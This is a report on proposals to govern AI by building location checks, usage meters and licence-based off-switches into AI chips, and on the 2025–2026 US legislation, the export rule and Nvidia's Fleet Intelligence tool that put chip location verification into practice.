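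The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, but a successful forgery would look like a valid attestation.

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind were out of scope, meaning that its enclaves do not promise to resist them. AMD took the same position and planned no fix. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among Nvidia's goals. Nvidia's customers therefore depend on processors whose makers do not promise that protection. The makers partly choose where to draw this boundary. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different flaw that required physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described that flaw as outside the threat model.

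### Who owns the building

Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He is right about the advertising, which often promises that even the cloud provider cannot read a customer's data. Yet Intel's position is reasonable for most cloud customers. At Google's data centres, an outsider would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, and an insider would risk being reported by colleagues. A provider caught spying on one customer could lose many others. Most customers worry more about hackers, curious administrators and privacy law, and enclaves help with all three.

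If an export-control agency requires the operator of a foreign data centre to prove that its GPUs run only approved software, the operator itself is the suspect. It owns the building, employs the guards and can practise on spare servers for as long as it likes. Its staff may have no reason to report tampering and may face punishment if they do. If a server with eight AI GPUs costs $300,000, then $1,000 of tampering equipment is a third of one per cent of that price, and the operator may be able to reuse the equipment on other servers.

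The agency cannot rely on knowing which building the server is in, because an ordinary enclave attestation may not include that information. The Ritual engineer pointed out that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel processor could run it in a basement and produce an attestation that looks like one from Google's data centre. Intel plans to let operators sign a statement that they control a particular processor. This would help customers who trust Google recognise its machines, but it would do little for an agency if the company under investigation signed the statement.

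Some hardware is designed to resist a hostile owner. In the late 1990s IBM began selling the 4758, a small secure computer that erased its keys if anyone opened its case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. Banks had used similar devices since the 1980s. But these devices are small and rarely need maintenance. An AI server is much harder to seal because it needs powerful cooling, replacement parts and fast connections to other servers.

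## Proposals to govern AI through chip security features, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have proposed using the security features of AI chips to enforce rules on the companies that own them. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature in or around an AI chip that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's use. The mildest proposals would have a chip report its location or how much work it has done. The strictest would stop the chip from working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence.

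### Why regulators look to chips

Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms or data sets, which anyone can copy and send abroad, because each chip is in one place at a time and few companies can make them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that Nvidia leads the design of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC leads their manufacture. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023 (less than 0.00025%). A rule could therefore cover these chips without affecting phones or ordinary PCs.

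Governments already base rules on computing power, but they have few ways to check compliance. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures.

Export controls have a similar weakness. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the controls give officials no way to see where a chip goes after its first sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US prosecutors dismantled it.

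### The 2024 reports

Much of the later work builds on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS argued that chips already on sale had much of what a regulator would need. Its examples were iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps, servers that Google checks remotely, and multiplayer games that use a TPM to combat cheating.

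In CNAS's design, every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a security module that stops the chip from working unless it has current firmware and, where a rule requires one, a current operating licence. A secure enclave would also let the owner prove facts about a training run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing the model.

Chip makers would mainly have to add physical defences. CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of these features do not usually resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand. It distinguished three settings:

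- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery.
- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery.
- In an *openly adversarial* setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

CNAS proposed to start with a firmware update that checks for a licence. Later chips would be *tamper-evident*, meaning an inspector could see whether someone had opened them, and eventually tamper-proof. CNAS estimated that leading companies could do the work in 18 months to four years.

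CNAS also wanted manufacturers to install the features before governments had decided how to use them. It wrote that once the features were in the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately". This resembled the upgrade path that Schoen had warned about in 2005, but CNAS presented it as an advantage. It suggested that the US could promise chip makers easier access to foreign markets in return for installing the features. That December, CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) called existing export controls "challenging to target well" and recommended conditional export licences.

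Also in 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, studied how such mechanisms might exempt chips from export controls. Ansari describes two of their designs. Under *offline licensing*, a GPU whose licence had expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance. In a *fixed set*, chips could exchange data at full speed only with one another, so that a buyer could not join many small sets into one large training cluster. RAND compared offline licensing with Intel On Demand, a service that charges customers to unlock features already in their processors.

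### Reporting how much work a chip has done

O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, developed these ideas after a workshop in August 2024. Their mildest proposal is *compute accounting*. A meter on the chip counts something that rises with use, such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the total with its private key. A regulator checks the signatures and adds up the totals for all the chips in a training run.

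The signing key and the secure enclave already exist, but a meter that a hostile owner cannot falsify would be new. Nvidia's H100 has counters for its operations and memory traffic, but Ansari points out that firmware can access them and that Nvidia designed them for debugging. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode also switches them off.

Even with accurate meters, a company could report only 8,000 of the 10,000 chips it used, so the regulator also needs to know which chips worked together. If chips encrypt everything they send one another, whoever issues the keys can see how many chips are in the cluster and limit that number. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already encrypt those links to protect customers' models, so chipmakers may build part of this mechanism for commercial reasons.

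O'Gara and colleagues identify a serious weakness in limits on cluster size. An owner who tampered with only a few devices could use them to pass the combined results of each training step between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The cost of cheating would then grow much more slowly than the number of chips. Training methods that need little communication make the problem worse. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between chips on different continents.

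Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, try to detect GPU use without trusted meters. They assume the owner may have altered both the server and the GPU. The regulator sends the GPU a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication on random numbers, and times the answer. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer. A late answer can suggest that the GPU is busy, but it doesn't identify the GPU or its workload. Monfared and colleagues call these measurements heuristic indicators. Some of the puzzles also use considerable power.

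### Measuring distance with a clock

Location verification checks that a chip is where its export authorisation says it should be. Suppose a data centre in Singapore has bought chips that it may not move to China. The check works like this:

1. A landmark server in Singapore, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
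3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest possible distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip is not there.

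A slow reply proves much less, because congestion, an indirect cable route and the time the chip takes to sign all add to the delay. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, so it could be in Shenzhen or in the room next to the server. The owner can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

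The regulator has to decide which signal speed to assume. O'Gara and colleagues warn that satellite links or private cables could be faster than the usual internet routes, and radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply still puts the chip within 1,500 km. But an 18-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen only if the signal went through fibre, because by radio the chip could be up to 2,700 km away.

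Using several landmarks narrows down a chip's location, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated from each one. Location is still hard to establish near borders, since showing that a chip is less than 100 km from a landmark requires a reply within 1 millisecond, including the time for signing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements do not rule it out. That rule would make an honest owner with a slow connection look like a smuggler.

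The method is cheap because it needs no new chip. In a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Ansari cites, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The location check works only if the chip's key stays secret, because the response time measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. A decoy in Singapore that lacked the key would have to forward each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen, adding at least 26 milliseconds to the response. But if someone copied the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer every challenge itself while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. TEE.fail extracted keys of this kind from CPUs, though not from GPUs.

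### Recognising a chip without its key

Two research groups have looked for physical traits that could replace the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies a chip by the small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they arrive. A number called a seed sets the delays in the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The regulator would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold and use each seed only once, so the owner could not replay an old fingerprint.

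They rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They treated eight of each ten runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two checks always did. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the paired checks extends down to 98.5%. At the single-check error rate of 1.2%, a regulator checking 100,000 chips would get about 1,200 wrong results in each round, and chips should be harder to tell apart in a larger group.

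Timing is a bigger obstacle. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and 1% of that is 29 milliseconds, longer than the signal takes to reach Shenzhen and return. An owner who could speed up the calculation by 1% could therefore hide the move. Tee and Happel name overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed, as a way to do this. They have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes, or that an attacker cannot simulate them.

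Registering a single chip would also take about 1.7 hours, because weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds and each seed would need eight runs.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long each processing unit takes to reach different regions of the GPU's memory. On one chip, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. Their test distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy, but these were different models, with 170 and 188 processing units. A smuggler would leave a decoy of the same model, and for that case Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

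Their location results are stronger. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time replies from a server with a rented Nvidia B200. One of 169 devices gave a physically impossible reading. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the same arithmetic puts the server within 79 km of that device. With fewer devices nearby, the method could place an older V100 only to within 270 km.

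But the timed replies came from the server's network connection, and the GPU test ran separately. A server near the landmarks could answer the timing test and forward the GPU test to a chip in another country. Alpay and Alpay describe the method as suitable for cooperative operators, which limits its use against smugglers.

### Licences that run out

A licence goes further than a report because the chip itself acts on the result. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator signs a message that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work. Suppose licence 12 gives chip 4471 enough clock cycles for a week:

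- The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the factory has stored where the owner cannot change it. A forged licence fails.
- The chip accepts licence numbers only in rising order, so the owner cannot use licence 12 again next week.
- The licence names chip 4471, so chip 4472 rejects it.

When the week's cycles run out, the chip slows down or stops. O'Gara and colleagues compare this scheme with Secure Boot, and the signature check is a standard commercial security feature. The meter and the memory that holds the last licence number need more protection than usual, because the owner can tamper with them by cutting the power or opening the case.

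Nvidia has throttled its customers' chips before. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, a driver that Nvidia released by mistake removed the limit from the first model, and by May 2022 miners had software that ran the limited cards at full speed. Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, but the limit lasted little more than a year against customers who could make money by removing it. A hardened licence check should be harder to defeat, but the owner of a smuggled AI chip would have much more to gain.

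### A second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hardest case, in which the chip's owner may be a government. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor* that handles all data going in and out of the chip. It could count the chip's computations, check its location, require a licence or block certain kinds of training. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the keys and, optionally, blow thousands of tiny fuses to destroy the chip. An early description of the idea, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), included the basic requirement that nobody be able to bypass the check without leaving the device permanently unusable.

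The rules would be in firmware, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The power to approve updates could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, which would help address the old fear of a hidden back door but would not give control back to an owner who disagreed with the rules.

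Early versions would reuse as much existing technology as possible. Confidential computing already supplies encryption and attestation, and a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras could substitute for the sealed enclosure. The enclosure is the hardest new part because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other small devices.

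False alarms would also be expensive. If each chip's enclosure raised one every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day, and each false alarm could destroy a working chip.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical security to take several years and early versions to compromise on it. They also accept that even better engineering would not let a chip detect whether someone using a model to search for software flaws means to repair them or exploit them.

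### Off-switches throughout the chip

A single check gives an attacker a single target. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the same study, explain that someone who disturbs a chip's voltage at exactly the right moment can make it accept firmware with an invalid signature. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in every chip, each in charge of some essential task, such as directing data left or right. Each block works independently:

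1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

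The chip stops working when new licences stop arriving, so the regulator doesn't have to send an "off" signal, which a smuggler could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks that check licences without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to steal from the chip.

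Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie mainly assumes that the attacker is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The more ambitious goal is to resist a state working openly.

The design moves much of the danger to the regulator's private key. A thief with that key could issue unlimited licences, and the regulator could not replace the matching public key in chips already sold, because it is part of the circuit. Intel had a similar problem when someone published HDCP's master key. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, all chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backups, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign each licence. The signing rule might also make the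 system easier for other countries to accept. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that power.

### Which proposals reuse existing security

The table runs from reporting to shutdown. The proposals generally need more new hardware as they become stricter.

| Proposal and rule | Reused parts | New parts | Assumed attacker | Proposers' view of readiness |
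|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting: report how much work a chip has done | Signing keys, enclaves, performance counters | Meters that the owner cannot falsify | Well funded, possibly a state | Needs more research |
| Location verification: keep the chip where its export authorisation allows | The chip's signing key | Landmark servers | An owner who may try to extract the key | Feasible soon in software |
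| Fixed set: keep clusters below a set size | Root of trust, encrypted links | Enforced limits on connections | Well funded, possibly a state | Needs more research |
| Operating licence: run only with current permission | Signature checks, as in Secure Boot | Protected meters and memory, physical defences | From a cautious company to an open adversary | 18 months to four years of work |
| Flexible guarantees: obey rules that governments can update | Confidential computing, network cards | Sealed enclosure, guarantee processor | A state | Some version feasible, strong security several years away |
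| Embedded off-switches: stop without regular permission | Standard cryptographic circuits | Thousands of blocks in each new chip | A secret $1 billion project, ideally also a state | Suits current factories, but new chips take years to spread |

Reusing existing components saves time, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that these were "designed with different threat models than those assumed for our purposes". The designs meant to resist a hostile owner with a laboratory depend on hardware that nobody has yet put into AI chips.

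Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding that hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers had started when the study appeared in April 2025, the full 3.7 to 7.9 years would have ended between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies had finished their biggest data centres, so they also explored changes to firmware and software.

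Location verification can run on chips that customers already own. In 2025, it became the first of these proposals that both Nvidia and members of the US Congress took up.

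## Chip location checks from customer tool to export control, 2025 to December 2026

In the spring of 2025, before Nvidia acted, Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill on AI chips. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, had designed chips. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, his bill would have regulators track AI chips after their sale and stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence. The start-up block resembled the operating licences that CNAS had proposed in 2024.

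The Chip Security Act, which reached Congress that May, focused on tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in the Senate, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that, before exporting AI chips, their makers would have to include technology to verify the chips' location.

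The sponsors wanted to stop chip smuggling into China, but nobody knows how much there is. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* cited reports that Chinese companies had obtained over $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia GPUs in three months. At $300,000 per eight-GPU server, that is about 27,000 chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

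Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

### China asks about back doors

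China's government was the first to act on the proposals. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers within the limits of US export controls. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking functions and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk that the chip posed to Chinese users and to supply documents.

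Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within a week in a post headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs had no such features and should never have them, because hackers would find and exploit any off-switch built into a chip. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected the comparison some people had made to phones that their owners can locate or erase remotely, because those are optional software features under the user's control.

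The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and the Chinese government had another reason to raise the alarm, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But part of the regulator's argument did not depend on finding a back door. Nvidia can change a chip's behaviour through firmware updates, and members of Congress were proposing to dictate some of that behaviour. Although Nvidia could truthfully deny that the H20 had a tracking function, it could not promise what US law would require of later chips or updates.

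### An optional tool for data centres

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced the software it now calls Fleet Intelligence, which customers could install to monitor their own GPUs. It fitted Reber's distinction well because it was optional and under the user's control.

A company with thousands of GPUs in several countries has ordinary reasons to want such a tool, such as noticing when GPUs overheat, fail or sit idle. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was still promoting the tool in May 2026. It was free and partly open source, and it could show customers where their GPUs were, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically.

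Nvidia's attestation service could already identify an individual chip but not locate it. Nvidia planned to estimate a chip's location from how long its messages took to reach servers that Nvidia runs, the method researchers had proposed for export controls. GPS would not have worked because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explained.

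Nvidia must have known that the tool might be used for export controls, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. It had also acknowledged that software to report a chip's location was technically feasible. But no customer had to use the tool until November 2026.

### A unanimous vote and an objection

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. Technology and semiconductor trade associations objected in a letter that the technology was untested and needed years of further review. They wanted it "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect.

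CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, called this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It said prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100, and that adding location would be a small change because chips already report their temperature and power use. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switches and had worked on firmware at Intel, also thought Nvidia could make that change without much work. The same article cited research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

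Those answers deal with whether Nvidia can build the system, not how well it would work against a smuggler with money and time. A prototype on a cooperative owner's server can't show that. The associations were right that this needed testing, but the test requires skilled attackers more than a global deployment.

Other critics doubted that location was the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location meant little unless one also knew who was using it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Nvidia's tool now monitors over 100,000 GPUs, which undercuts the objection about scale. The objection about users has proved much stronger, and the US government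 acted on the same concern in November.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described another way to detect that a chip has moved, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm one another's presence. This shows that the systems are still together but not where they are, so a smuggler could escape notice, but only by moving the whole cluster.

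*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, in which the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation argued for the bill, treated this variety as an advantage because companies could choose the method that suited them, and the Commerce Department could require more if their choices proved inadequate.

### From a deadline to an assessment

The bill's requirements changed between 2025 and 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House bill and twice drafted a version for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, would have given the Commerce Department a year to make location verification a condition of export. Congress left it out of the defence act it passed that December. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June 2026, would start with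 a study.

| Provision | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Commerce prepares the requirement | Commerce assesses possible mechanisms and their costs, and reports within 210 days |
| Requirement within a year | Exported chips have a mechanism that permits location verification | Exported chips have a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern" |
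| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The final rule may require reports when a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any improvements it identifies | Commerce may require them if it finds them appropriate |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

If a defence bill containing the amendment became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report by 29 July 2027, propose a rule by 27 September and issue the final rule by 31 December 2027. It would have only 60 days to turn its report into a proposed rule. The amendment takes effect only if both chambers pass a defence bill that contains it and the president signs the bill.

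The one-year deadline therefore remained, but the duty became weaker and more flexible. It applies only to the extent that it is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's report. A company might also comply without new software, because both versions count two other things as chip security mechanisms: regular on-site audits and regular statements from a US-based company that it still controls all its chips. Exporters could use timed messages to landmark servers instead. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

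The shift from location to diversion also makes the technical task easier. Under the 2025 draft, a licence holder would have had to report a chip that turned up in the wrong country, even a friendly one. The 2026 amendment covers chips that reach a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A rough measurement can distinguish Malaysia from most of China, even if it cannot identify a building.

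Both versions state that nothing in them directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The 2026 amendment adds that it does not direct Commerce to order physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States.

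This answers the complaint that the bill would force Nvidia to install an off-switch. But the amendment does not forbid Commerce from requiring one, and it leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, two years after enactment and each year for three more years. A Chinese regulator who distrusted Reber's assurances in 2025 would have little reason to trust them after reading this text.

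The later studies could be valuable for a different reason, since Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale. Public debate about location checks has included very few such estimates, though it has included many of the cost of building the checks.

### What CSET found

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It compared the ways a regulator could find out where chips are, judging them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

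CSET favored delay-based checks, which it calls ping-based location verification, and visits by inspectors. It preferred pings to other location technologies, to inventory software, and to inspections by post or video. Pings cost less than visits and become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows. CSET proposes using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

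The location check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip has gone from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, but not to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. The Hong Kong case does not matter for US export controls, because they treat Hong Kong as part of China.

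CSET concluded that location checks could be deployed "for a feasible but non-trivial cost". Brass and Aarne's estimate of under $1 million sounds more optimistic, but it covered only the landmarks, which are probably the cheapest part of the system. Someone also has to record where each chip belongs, track its resale, and pay inspectors to visit when it stops responding.

A smuggled chip would probably go silent, because its new owner has no reason to answer pings. A chip that was broken, in storage or behind a failed network connection would also go silent. If 1% of 100,000 chips went silent for innocent reasons, inspectors would have to separate those 1,000 from the smuggled ones. CSET therefore expected location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that they had significant shortcomings that limited their value and had received too little attention.

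CSET suggested that regulators first let each company choose its method, then use what they learned from a testing period to decide whether to require a particular one. This is a sensible way to resolve the dispute over the trade associations' letter, because companies would gain experience with the checks before the government settled on a design.

CSET wanted one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however many times the chip changes hands. That body could be the Commerce Department, the chip designers or trusted third parties. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommended that a third party certified by the department run the landmark and reporting servers. If Nvidia ran them, it would police its own customers, and each smuggler it exposed might cost it sales or embarrass it in Washington. An independent operator would still need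 Nvidia's help to recognise genuine chips.

### Chips that never leave the building

A company in China can rent computing power from a data centre abroad instead of smuggling chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule to restrict such rentals. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

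The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This restriction does not cover recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the agency considers unusually likely routes for diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

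*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, put the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,824, and about 758 H100s would reach the threshold.

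Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 1,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Chinese companies. The rented chips' combined score is about 11.1 million, below the threshold. If the data centre rents those companies 100 more, the score rises to 12.7 million and it needs a licence. The chips haven't moved, so a location check would give the same result.

To enforce this part of the rule, officials need to know who the customers are and who owns them. The agency requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. An Nvidia GPU's attestation does not identify who is renting it. An intermediary whose address raises no suspicion could therefore hide a Chinese customer from both the location check and the data centre.

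The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already sold significant computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk future export restrictions. The public may comment until 19 January 2027.

### Nvidia makes the tool compulsory

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", specialist companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for the Bureau of Industry and Security's audits. It also promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide and to keep visiting customers' sites.

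Nvidia repurposed Fleet Intelligence in the sense used here. Customers had adopted it to look after their own GPUs, and Nvidia then required one group of customers to use it to help enforce US export controls. The software could already identify and locate chips, so it needed no new function. Nvidia changed who decides whether to install it and who receives the results. Fleet Intelligence is still software and still does not shut chips down, so Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches. But the tool is no longer optional for these customers, and being optional was half of the distinction Reber had drawn in 2025.

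Nvidia acted without waiting for Congress. Martin reported that the US government was scrutinizing the company's compliance with export controls more closely, and that Huang was due to testify that week. Nvidia may have wanted to set its own requirement while it could still influence the law, and to keep selling to countries that officials had just named as smuggling risks.

Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. This suggests how Nvidia can enforce its requirement without an off-switch. Neoclouds that want the next generation of GPUs have a strong reason to accept Nvidia's terms, though companies that already have all the chips they want have less reason. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date.

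Customers abroad had mixed feelings, according to their suppliers. Richard Rudometkin is vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that he supported safeguards against smugglers but worried the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was happy to promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped them get approval.

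His answer shows how the government's rule and Nvidia's tool may reinforce each other. Exports to Malaysia now need a licence, so a customer may volunteer for monitoring in the hope of getting one, even if no law requires monitoring. Huizenga's amendment would encourage the same exchange by asking Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. No public evidence yet shows that using Fleet Intelligence improves an applicant's chances.

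### How many chips the tool reaches

Nvidia said on 30 November that Fleet Intelligence covered "over 100,000 datacenter GPUs" and that the number was growing. That is a small fraction of the chips it has sold. At a company conference in October 2025, Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and had shipped 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. He counted each Blackwell chip twice because its package contains two pieces of silicon, so the total is about 7 million packages, of which 100,000 is 1.4%.

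The share in December 2026 is probably lower, since Nvidia has sold chips for another year. Huang forecast 20 million GPUs, or 10 million packages, of the Blackwell generation and its successor by the end of 2026. If Nvidia met that forecast, the total is about 14 million and the tool covers about 0.7%. These figures are rough because "over 100,000" could mean a larger number and some older chips are no longer in use. But even 200,000 monitored GPUs would be less than 3% of the October 2025 total.

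This percentage overstates the gap in one respect, because a large share of Nvidia's GPUs are in the United States, where export controls do not require a location check. A better comparison would count only the GPUs at non-US neoclouds, but Nvidia has not published how many there are or how many of them it monitors.

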